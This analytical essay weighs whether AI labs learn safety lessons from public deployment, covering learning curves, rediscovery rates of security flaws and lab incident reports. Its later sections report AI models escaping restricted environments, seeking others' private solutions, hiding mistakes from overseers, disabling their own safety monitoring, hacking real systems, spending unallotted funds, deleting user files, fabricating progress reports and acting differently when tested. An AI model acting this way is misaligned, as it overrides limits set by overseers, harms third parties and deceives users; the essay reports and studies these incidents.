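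Haunschild and Sullivan's data also show how easily the passage of time can be mistaken for experience. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86, and the industry as a whole improved similarly. Their chart of this decline has "Cumulative Industry Experience" on the horizontal axis, but the points on that axis are calendar periods. Aircraft, training and regulations also changed over those decades.

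Aircraft design has continued to matter. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the fatal accident rate of fourth-generation jets, averaged over ten years, at 0.04 per million flights. The rate for third-generation jets is at least three times as high. Fourth-generation jets have computers that stop pilots from taking the plane outside safe limits, so an airline can become safer by buying new planes without learning anything itself. Airbus sells such planes, and its figures leave out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause. New generations of aircraft also draw on operating experience, since engineers design each one partly around the accidents of the last.

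Operating makes an industry safer largely because it produces failures that somebody investigates and has the power to act on. These failures needn't be disasters. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, on nuclear power, notes that some minor incidents have provided invaluable lessons with very little publicity. This is encouraging for AI labs, which have plenty of minor failures to study. But because learning depends on investigating failures and acting on the findings, the number of users is a poor measure of how much a lab is learning.

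### The case for imperfect cars

The closest precedent for the labs' argument comes from self-driving cars. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared allowing these cars in America once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of the hundreds of possible futures it considered, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

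Early release has two benefits in this argument. A car that is 10% safer than the human driver it replaces saves lives from the first day, even if it never improves. Early release saves more lives if driving on real roads makes the cars improve faster, but Kalra and Groves couldn't measure how much faster, so they assumed it in their model. Few AI releases have a benefit like the first one. A new chatbot doesn't usually replace something that was killing more people, so a lab that defends its release on safety grounds has to rely much more on learning from deployment.

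Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, released its cars at a much higher standard than 10%. By October 2023 they had covered 7.1 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and a comparison by Waymo's own researchers found about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers in the same areas. A later comparison covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. So the cars were already much safer than human drivers before they had driven most of those miles. Much of the earlier improvement came from simulation and years of driving with trained staff ready to take over, which is closer to limited deployment than to general release.

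These figures are encouraging about Waymo's cars, but they don't test RAND's claim about learning. Nobody released a large fleet that was 10% safer to see how quickly it would improve, so we don't know whether Waymo would have reached 80% sooner that way.

Early release can also cut learning short. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her along the road. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Rivals could still study the accident, but Cruise's own fleet was no longer gaining experience.

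### Three things that rise together

With AI, cumulative use and calendar time rise together as they did in Nordhaus's industries, and so does a third thing, the generation of the model. Let $F$ be the rate of some failure per conversation, $U$ cumulative use, and $G$ the number of model generations so far. Suppose each new generation lowers $\ln F$ by $m$ for reasons that have nothing to do with users, such as better training methods:

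$$\ln F = \text{constant} - b\ln U - ht - mG$$

If use grows at a steady rate $g$ and labs release $k$ generations a year, the apparent learning exponent is

$$b + \frac{h + mk}{g}$$

A lab's failures could fall steadily as its user base grew, producing a convincing learning curve, even if $b$ were zero and the lab had learned nothing from its users.

The bias can also go the other way. People who want to get round a model's safeguards learn from each other, so the failure rate of a model that never changed might rise over time, which would make $h$ negative. A new generation can also bring new kinds of failure, as OpenAI found in 2026 with the model it had trained to work alone for long periods, and this could make $m$ negative. In either case the apparent exponent could be lower than the true one, and the lab's record would then understate how much it was learning from use.

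The wartime results do allow a rough calculation of how long one lab's absence would delay the others. Suppose that all labs learn from each other's experience (which may be too generous), that cumulative use triples every year, and that one lab accounts for a quarter of it. If that lab had never deployed and its users had not gone elsewhere, the industry would always have had three quarters as much experience. Making up the difference takes

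$$\frac{\ln(4/3)}{\ln 3} \approx 0.26 \text{ years}$$

or about three months. That is the delay if all the improvement comes from use. If only part of it does, the delay shrinks in proportion, because the rest of the improvement arrives anyway. Experience accounted for between 40% and 67% of the wartime savings, and those shares would make the delay one to two months.

These inputs are only illustrative, and military production is very different from AI safety. But the delay caused by one lab holding back depends on how fast use is growing, the lab's share of that use, and how much of the improvement comes from use. For a given share of improvement from use, a steeper learning curve does not change the delay, so an industry that is learning very quickly from its users may lose very little time if one lab holds back.

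Better estimates would need cases in which use, time and model generation vary separately. A lab could keep the same model in service while its use grew, and track how often a particular failure occurred. The model wouldn't learn from its users unless the lab retrained it, so any improvement would have to come from changes around it, such as better filters, or in how people used it. A lab could also give the same model to different groups of customers at different times, and see whether later groups met fewer failures on their first day. This would resemble the comparison between the two shifts at the car plant.

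Even a good estimate would cover only failures that happen often enough to be measured. A lab can see complaints about wrong answers fall every month and learn nothing about a rare failure that could do far more damage. One of Three Mile Island's two reactors melted down in 1979. In the years before the accident, the other had the lowest outage risk of the 47 plants, even though it had the same type of faulty valve.

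## How often does someone else make the same discovery?

The length of a lab's head start depends on the rediscovery rate, $r$, which people have tried to measure in science, patents and software security. Their estimates range from nearly every discovery to about one in five thousand, mostly because they counted different things.

### The case for inevitability

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that inventions come when the conditions are right, and that "singletons", made by only one person, are rare. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) extends the argument to the most celebrated inventions in patent law. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on the same day as Elisha Gray, and at least eight people developed steamboats around the same time.

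Lemley gives several reasons why different people make the same invention at about the same time. Many people respond to the same consumer demand. A sudden change in supply, such as much cheaper batteries, makes the same products possible for everyone at once. Most inventions are small steps, and each tends to come soon after the one before it. Inventors also work within the same laws of physics and draw on the same published knowledge. All of this applies to AI labs, which sell similar products and build them in similar ways.

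But a list of duplicate discoveries isn't enough to calculate a rate. Ogburn and Thomas didn't count the discoveries that only one person made, so we don't know whether their 148 cases came from two hundred discoveries or two million. Lemley also cites evidence that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. That figure has a similar problem because it leaves out inventions that nobody else used, which don't lead to lawsuits.

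The answer also depends on how broadly we define a discovery. Many people invented "the steamboat", but far fewer would have come up with any one design. Many labs might discover that users can persuade a model to ignore its safeguards, while only one finds a particular method and builds a test for it. A lab's contribution looks larger the more narrowly its findings are described, so the lab and its critics can each choose the description that supports their case.

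### Counting all the discoveries

Clancy reviews several attempts to count the duplicates in a whole population of discoveries. In 1966, Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. If they were halfway through those projects on average, the chance of being beaten on any one project is about 2.5%. This is consistent with the 63%, since a scientist who faces a 2.5% risk on each of 40 projects has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

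Hill and Stein had better data. Biologists who work out a protein's shape normally submit it to a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on the same protein before either could read the other's results. This happened with 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine, because a new word often meant that someone had borrowed an idea from another field. Later papers also used 3,488 of the new words. For 197 of those (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Some of these cases were probably the same author using the word in two papers, and Clancy thinks the true figure is more like 2% to 3%.

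Two other methods give much lower figures. Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets, and found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. That is far below 1%, but the method detects a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds studied patent interferences, the proceedings that the American patent office used until 2013 to decide which of two applicants had invented something first. Clancy divides the 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014 by roughly 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of about 0.02%.

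Interferences probably miss many reinventions, because an inventor who finds an earlier patent may never apply. Clancy looked at applications that examiners rejected because someone else had already made the invention. He estimates from these that inventors reinvent up to 8% of patented inventions over the following decade, or about 0.8% a year. He doesn't put much weight on this estimate either, since some of those applicants may have been copying.

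The protein figure is the most reliable, because the database recorded the work before either team could have heard of the other and given up. But duplicate discoveries are unusually easy to count with proteins, since two teams that solve the same protein have clearly done the same thing. Two labs that both report "deceptive behaviour" may be describing quite different failures.

### From coincidences to waiting times

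Clancy turns these figures into a rough waiting time by assuming that a project takes a year and carries a 2% to 3% risk that someone else publishes first. If the scientist drops the project and that risk stays the same every year, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years is between

$$0.97^{20} \approx 54\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$$

If projects take two years, the same risk is spread over twice the time, so the range rises to 74–82%. On these figures, most discoveries would not be made by anyone else for decades.

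This would support a lab's claim that its findings are its own, but the calculation assumes the same rate for every discovery, and Clancy presents good evidence that promising ideas attract far more people. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein would bring, using only facts that scientists knew before they started work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predictions attracted more teams, and the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that several teams solved independently also brought their papers an average of 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for other proteins.

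Other fields show the same pattern. In Hagstrom's survey, highly cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, even after he allowed for how much they had published. Patent examiners also cite valuable patents more often when they reject later applications as unoriginal. If the chance that someone makes an important discovery is 10% a year, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years falls to 12%.

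This explains how Ogburn and Thomas could find so many coincidences among famous discoveries when coincidences are rare overall. It also makes an average rate misleading here too. Suppose the average is 2.5% a year because a fifth of ideas have a 10% chance of being discovered each year and the rest have about a 0.6% chance. The chance that nobody makes a randomly chosen discovery in 20 years is then 73%, not the 60% implied by the average. The average overstates the chance that someone else will discover most ideas, and greatly understates it for the most promising ones.

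People choose what to work on by how important it looks beforehand, so few look for discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Clancy concludes that these discoveries are the fragile ones, because if one scientist gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else succeeds.

Some safety research probably fits this description, but failures that come from real use may not. The spammers who used GPT-3 to promote dubious medicine wanted to make money, and they would have tried the same thing on any similar model. Deployment can therefore expose a failure that no researcher thought worth looking for, and it can do so at every lab that deploys. A lab that misses the discovery is more likely to have overlooked or misunderstood the failure than never to have encountered it.

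If the chance of rediscovery is 3% or even 10% a year, then over a two-year window a discovery arrives nearly two years earlier than it otherwise would have. The advance is short only if rediscovery is several times more common than in any of these studies of science.

### Does the rate stay constant?

Clancy's calculation also assumes that the rate never changes. Testing that requires cases where one group didn't hear about another's discoveries for years, and wars and closed borders have produced a few.

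The First World War split scientists into two camps. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. They also found that the titles of the two sides' papers, which were similar before the war, grew less alike every year during it. If discoveries arrived on a fixed schedule, the two sides should have kept making the same ones. But titles show only what scientists chose to study, and the war itself may have pushed the two sides towards different problems.

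Soviet mathematics was isolated for much longer. Andrei Kolmogorov began producing important results on probability in the 1930s and trained students in Moscow for decades. Americans did much less work in the areas his school developed. After the borders opened, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

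These cases suggest that a discovery can be within reach for decades without anyone making it, but they don't show how often that happens with important discoveries. Borjas and Doran found that the total number of papers and the citations to them didn't change much after Soviet mathematicians arrived in America. Perhaps the most important Soviet results had already reached America, or Americans had found them independently.

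Hearing about a discovery stops some people from repeating it. When the American patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5% to 15%. The effect is fairly small, but patents are hard to search, and AI researchers probably hear about a rival's announcement much sooner.

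### Flaws in software

Looking for faults in an AI model is more like looking for security flaws in software than like solving a protein's structure. Many people examine the same product, often with the same tools, and a flaw exists whether or not anyone thinks it is important. One big difference is that everyone who examines a web browser examines the same code, while a rival lab has its own model, which may not share the fault. The software figures therefore apply best to failures that most models of a given capability share.

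In security, researchers can also observe the counterfactual almost directly, because some people who find flaws keep them secret. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained a private research group's 2002–2016 records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Since the group hadn't told anyone, Ablon and Bogart could see how long it took others to find and publish the same flaws.

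Exploits in the study lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws they used became public. Calculating this average required assuming that flaws became public at a constant rate, because many were still secret when the study ended. The assumption fits quite well. With a constant rate and a mean of 6.9 years, a quarter of the flaws should become public within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three quarters within 9.6. The study's estimates without this assumption were 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years, so others found some flaws sooner than expected, but the rest of the pattern is close.

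Ablon and Bogart also looked for signs of which flaws would last. They compared types of flaw, operating systems, open and closed code, and types of exploit, and found no significant differences, but with only 127 exploits in this sample, they could easily have missed real ones. Still, if professionals can't tell which of their secrets others will soon find, an AI lab may not be able to either.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public and internal records of more than 2,600 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a security library. They counted how many flaws a second, separate party had also reported. The overall figure was 12.7%, compared with Ablon and Bogart's headline figure of 5.76% a year. The gap is wider over short periods:

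| Time since first discovery or report | Ablon and Bogart | Chrome | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| Three months | 0.9% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| One year | 5.8% | 10.2% | 21.9% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated their headline figure. They divided the 14 years into one-year windows, worked out what share of the group's flaws others had found in each, and took the median. A median doesn't show the years in which others found many flaws. With 30-day windows, the median was zero, even though others were still finding flaws. The stockpile also included flaws that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, and flaws whose status was unclear. The average life of 6.9 years, which excludes both, implies that others find about 13% in a year, which is between the figures for Chrome and Android.

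Over three months, though, the same average life implies only about 3.5%. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws from specialists who wanted to use them in attacks, and counted a rediscovery only when the public found the same flaw. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, even if one was Google's own automated testing system. Bug hunters often use similar tools and follow each other. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that even a hint of a flaw in a piece of code brings others to search it. Some of the quick duplicates may therefore not be independent.

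The figures for Chrome and Android level off after a few months, but people may still be able to find the flaws, since they have little reason to report one after the company has published a fix. The records are also incomplete. For example, two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL's own records credit only one of them.

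Estimates of a lab's head start vary widely with the figures we use. Over a two-year window, Ablon and Bogart's average life implies a head start of about 21 months. If Chrome's first-month pace continued, it would be about 11 months, and at Android's pace it would be 6 or 7. The easiest flaws are found first, so the pace would probably slow, and the head starts based on Chrome and Android would be longer.

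More serious flaws aren't always rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, a company that pays outsiders to find flaws in its clients' software, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% of those in the next tier. The most severe flaws may be harder to find even if more people look for them, and companies may fix them faster, leaving less time for a second report. If AI failures are similar, rivals could be least likely to find the worst ones soon.

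### When AI does the searching

These estimates date from before AI could find many security flaws, and duplicates now seem to be much more common in some projects. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the Linux kernel. Tarreau said the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By April 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct, and duplicate reports were arriving daily, which he said had "never happened before". Another kernel developer, who signs as greg k-h, said different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

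In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that maybe a third of the valid security flaws reported to Samba, a file-sharing project, are now reported more than once. He also wrote that the invalid reports are "all invalid in their own ways", so the duplicates aren't just AI models repeating the same mistake. The estimate is one developer's impression, but it is well above the 12.7% in the 2017 data.

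Part of the reason is that people are using the same tools, as the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl pointed out in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). A model that can find a flaw once can usually find it again. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran the same scans five times and compared the results with flaws that a conventional scanner had identified. Of the known flaws that models found at least once, 85% turned up in all five scans, compared with only 14% of the models' other reports.

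Different models' findings overlap much less. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a study by the security company Echo in which three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, searched the same three open-source projects. Of the 121 potential issues left after Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

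Even so, most flaws might not stay hidden, because duplicate findings can become common in a popular project even when any two searchers rarely find the same flaw. These numbers work out to about a 16% chance that any one of the other models would repeat a given finding. If ten more searchers each had that chance independently, at least one would repeat the finding 83% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since some flaws are hard for every model to find.

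Repeated attempts also make rediscovery more likely. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models could rediscover real flaws that AI had already found. The models could rediscover most of the flaws, but no single run found most of them. Four passes found about 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one pass, and spreading the passes across different models found even more. Difficulty varied a lot with the programming language. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, while 9 of the 11 that no model found were in C.

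For a while, others may be unable to find the flaws that the strongest models find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) took six flaws linked to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and gave three other models three attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, found none. That was in May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Once other people have a model that can find such flaws, experience with the kernel suggests that they can find the same one within days.

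## What have AI labs learned from real use that their tests had missed?

AI labs have described several failures that their tests missed, and most of the detailed accounts come from OpenAI. The labs discovered a few new types of failure, and they also learned how often known failures happen and what people use their systems for. In most cases, the failure had appeared before any public release, or people at the lab already had some reason to worry about it.

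### Misuse of GPT-3

The misuse of GPT-3 that OpenAI found between 2020 and 2022 is the best example of something a lab needed outside users to learn. OpenAI's staff noticed it by reviewing what customers were building and monitoring how they used the model. OpenAI wrote that it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse, and had anticipated others but underestimated how common they would be. It did not say how many cases belonged to each group.

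OpenAI had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, and that research had led it to prepare mainly for risks such as influence operations and malware. Experience also changed its view of influence operations. After limiting the length of GPT-3's outputs achieved little, the company came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be a greater risk than long articles.

OpenAI then adapted its detection work to the misuse it was seeing. It also put more effort into removing toxic material from the training data of later models, but it hardly needed to see spammers misuse its models to know to do that. It had filtered GPT-3's data less aggressively because it considered the model a research project, so deciding to sell access was reason enough to filter more.

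### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users soon complained. When one of them pretended to have an eating disorder, ChatGPT wrote affirmations that celebrated hunger, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the old version.

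According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. This evidence from real use helped persuade OpenAI to release a faulty model. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, so asking more users whether they liked the model was a poor way to catch the problem.

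Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and managers went ahead with the release because of the user trial's results, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

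Researchers had identified sycophancy and a likely cause about 18 months before OpenAI's update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found sycophancy in five AI assistants from three companies. It also found a likely cause, which was that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI learned from the release how bad the problem could get in one model, and that its own checks would miss it.

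Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to testers' impressions and decided that problems with a model's personality could block a launch. It could have done all of this before April. It also said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. OpenAI could not have learned this from a laboratory test, but it could have learned it from conversations it already had, because people were asking for such advice before the faulty update came out.

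### A model that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal access to a long-running model because of its behaviour. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI presented the episode as a lesson from use, but its first example came from an internal evaluation. The company had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel. The model instead got out of its restricted environment and published them on a public site, and competitors picked up the training improvement in those results. In another example, also on a scored task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions through a series of steps that might each have looked acceptable alone, but that nobody would have approved as a whole.

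Earlier models had usually given up when they ran into such restrictions. OpenAI had designed many of its safeguards to check one action at a time, and its existing tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. The failure was new in practice, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, called it "the most classic alignment failure of all", because writers on alignment had warned for years about models that pursue a task past the limits people set. Those warnings gave OpenAI a reason to test for persistence, but not the details it needed to build a good test.

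OpenAI got those details from the incidents. It reported that models that did better on the resulting tests also behaved more safely in use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

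This is the clearest example of a lab turning failures into better methods, but the check was limited. OpenAI gave no counts, and it tested the safeguards by replaying the kind of incident it had built them to stop. The model also did not always misbehave in the same way when replayed. Better evidence came after OpenAI restored access, when it saw no serious circumvention for several weeks.

### Failures that sat in the logs

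Later in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour, along with six cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them. On 27 occasions during training, one model left itself notes that rejected any obligation to be subservient. Another left notes about hiding mistakes from the people overseeing it. Models also invented data, fabricated a citation and messaged each other through an internal software store.

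By 16 October, OpenAI's list of rogue AI incidents had grown to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI had not found or disclosed them until months later. The company added four that week, all from June, and had learned of three only in August or September. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. In another, during testing, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it.

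OpenAI could have discovered these failures without more users by reading records it already had. In the hospital case, the automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem, and marked some of the answers correct. OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, and now monitors all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning for misbehaviour. In October it found two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring during internal coding work, and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company is developing tests for that tendency.

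Anthropic's incidents that summer came from cybersecurity tests, and the company learned from them without releasing anything. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three in which Claude had broken into another organisation's real systems. Each time, Claude's task was to break into a fictional network. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the test environment connected.

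Anthropic pointed out that Claude was running without the safeguards against hacking that released models have, so ordinary customers would have been less likely to trigger this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident five days after Anthropic announced its own. In the institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it use. The two organisations found related failures in Claude at about the same time, and neither learned of them from the public. However, both tests involved real systems. An isolated test might have shown that Claude could break into a network, but not that it would break into a real one.

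### Learning from conversations a lab already has

After a model has been in use for a while, a lab has far more conversations than its staff can read. Anthropic built a system called Clio, in which AI models sort millions of conversations with Claude into themes, so that staff can see what people use it for without reading individual chats (*Clio*, 2024). Anthropic has used Clio to find the most common tasks, compare speakers of different languages, and look for coordinated abuse.

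*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI used AI judges to search directly for failures. The judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then worked out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the rules in the Model Spec in these conversations as in others. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and made up progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, it took an ambiguous request as permission to delete whole rows of a spreadsheet. The judges also found problems that users did not seem to notice.

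More capable models were better judges of conversations, finding more of the real problems and raising fewer false alarms. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's earlier model o3, which did better than the still earlier o1. A lab with a better model can therefore learn new things from old conversations without releasing anything. That weakens the case for deploying more widely to find failures, at least for a lab that has not yet made good use of the conversations it has.

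The spreadsheet example also resembles a more serious problem. In July 2026 developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened. OpenAI had already warned of this type of failure, but the release added evidence of the damage it could do.

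### Simulating a release

OpenAI now also uses old conversations to predict what a new model will do. The method, which it calls deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use AI graders to search the replies for new types of misbehaviour, and to count the known types.
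4. If the company releases the model, make the same measurements on real conversations and compare.

A little algebra helps show why this might work. Let $p_s$ be the share of replies that the model has to give in situation $s$, and let $f_s$ be the chance that it misbehaves there. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is

$$R = \sum_s p_s f_s$$

A lab can measure $f_s$ before release by running the new model as often as it likes. It can learn $p_s$ only from real use, but the values from an older model are good enough if people ask the new model for roughly the same things.

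Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested simulated deployment on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They looked at types of misbehaviour that had become at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. In 13 comparisons where OpenAI's existing tests also gave a prediction, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times and the existing tests 7 times. The existing tests use prompts that had caused trouble before, so they are good for stress-testing a model but not for measuring how it usually behaves.

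The results for exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 types, but it did better on types whose rates had changed substantially, where it was closer for 8 of 11. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

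OpenAI then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model, to separate errors caused by the simulation from those caused by changes in what people asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, which did not reproduce the model's working environment well enough. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI's main difficulty was therefore measuring $f_s$, which doesn't require a release. The values of $p_s$ from the previous model's users were good enough for most purposes.

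Calculator hacking was also the only significant new type of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, which covered several months of these releases. It appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release using old conversations, they found it, so OpenAI could have caught it in advance. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. The study also left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, where other new failures may have occurred.

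Simulation also helps with another problem in ordinary tests: models can often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether sessions were tests. It classified at least 98.9% of sessions from each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Labs may have learned some things from real use because the model had no sign that it was being tested.

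The conversations needn't come from the public, either. OpenAI used 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave as an internal coding agent. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came out worse than its predecessor on most types of misbehaviour, so the company had a warning before its staff began using the model.

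The conversations don't have to be recent, either. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On average, predictions based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. This loss of accuracy is modest, given how much people's use of ChatGPT had changed since the WildChat conversations.

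### Which lessons needed a release?

Most of the main lessons are about new failures, how often known failures happen, or how people use the system. The GPT-5.6 case instead provided evidence of the damage a known failure could do.

| Lesson | Kind | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers wanted GPT-3 for dubious medical promotions | How people use the system | Outside customers |
| An update made GPT-4o much more sycophantic | Frequency of a known failure | General release, after testers had doubts |
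| Many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice | How people use the system | General release of earlier versions |
| A long-running model kept trying to get past restrictions | New failure in practice, old in theory | Internal tests and internal use |
| Claude broke into real systems during an exercise | New failure in practice | Cybersecurity tests |
| GPT-5.1 passed off arithmetic as web searches | New failure | General release, but simulation would have found it |
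| GPT-5.6 deleted developers' files | Damage from a known failure | General release, after a warning |

Deployment was hardest to replace as a way of learning how people use these systems. OpenAI had tried with some care to predict how people would misuse GPT-3, and had still prepared mainly for the wrong misuse. Simulation can't fill this gap because it leaves the user's side of each past conversation unchanged, so it can't show what people will do with an ability that earlier models lacked, or how spammers will respond to a new filter. After a large jump in capability, the old values of $p_s$ may be of little use.

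But rival labs can also learn this kind of lesson fairly easily, since people who want personal advice from ChatGPT will want it from other chatbots too. One more lab's release may therefore add little new knowledge.

Labs need some record of real use to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but an older model's record often gives a reasonable estimate. A lab that already has millions of conversations will therefore learn less about these rates from its next release than it did from its first. Rare failures are an exception, because a sample usually has to be very large to contain them. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. General release may eventually expose such a failure, but only after it has affected someone.

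The new failures are the weakest evidence for general release. The failures of the long-running model and Claude came from the models' own behavior, and the labs found them while only staff and testers had access. These failures are also closer to what alignment researchers fear most from advanced AI than spam or flattery is. The safety argument for general release would be stronger if the public had been finding failures of this kind that staff and testers could not find.

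### Labs as judges of their own strategy

Nearly all of this evidence comes from labs with a commercial interest in deploying. When OpenAI concludes that an episode supports iterative deployment, it is judging its own strategy, using records that outsiders can't see. It also has more reason to write about a failure that led to a fix than about one that taught it nothing, and problems that tests catch in time are rarely publicized. The published cases show that real use sometimes exposes problems that tests miss, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

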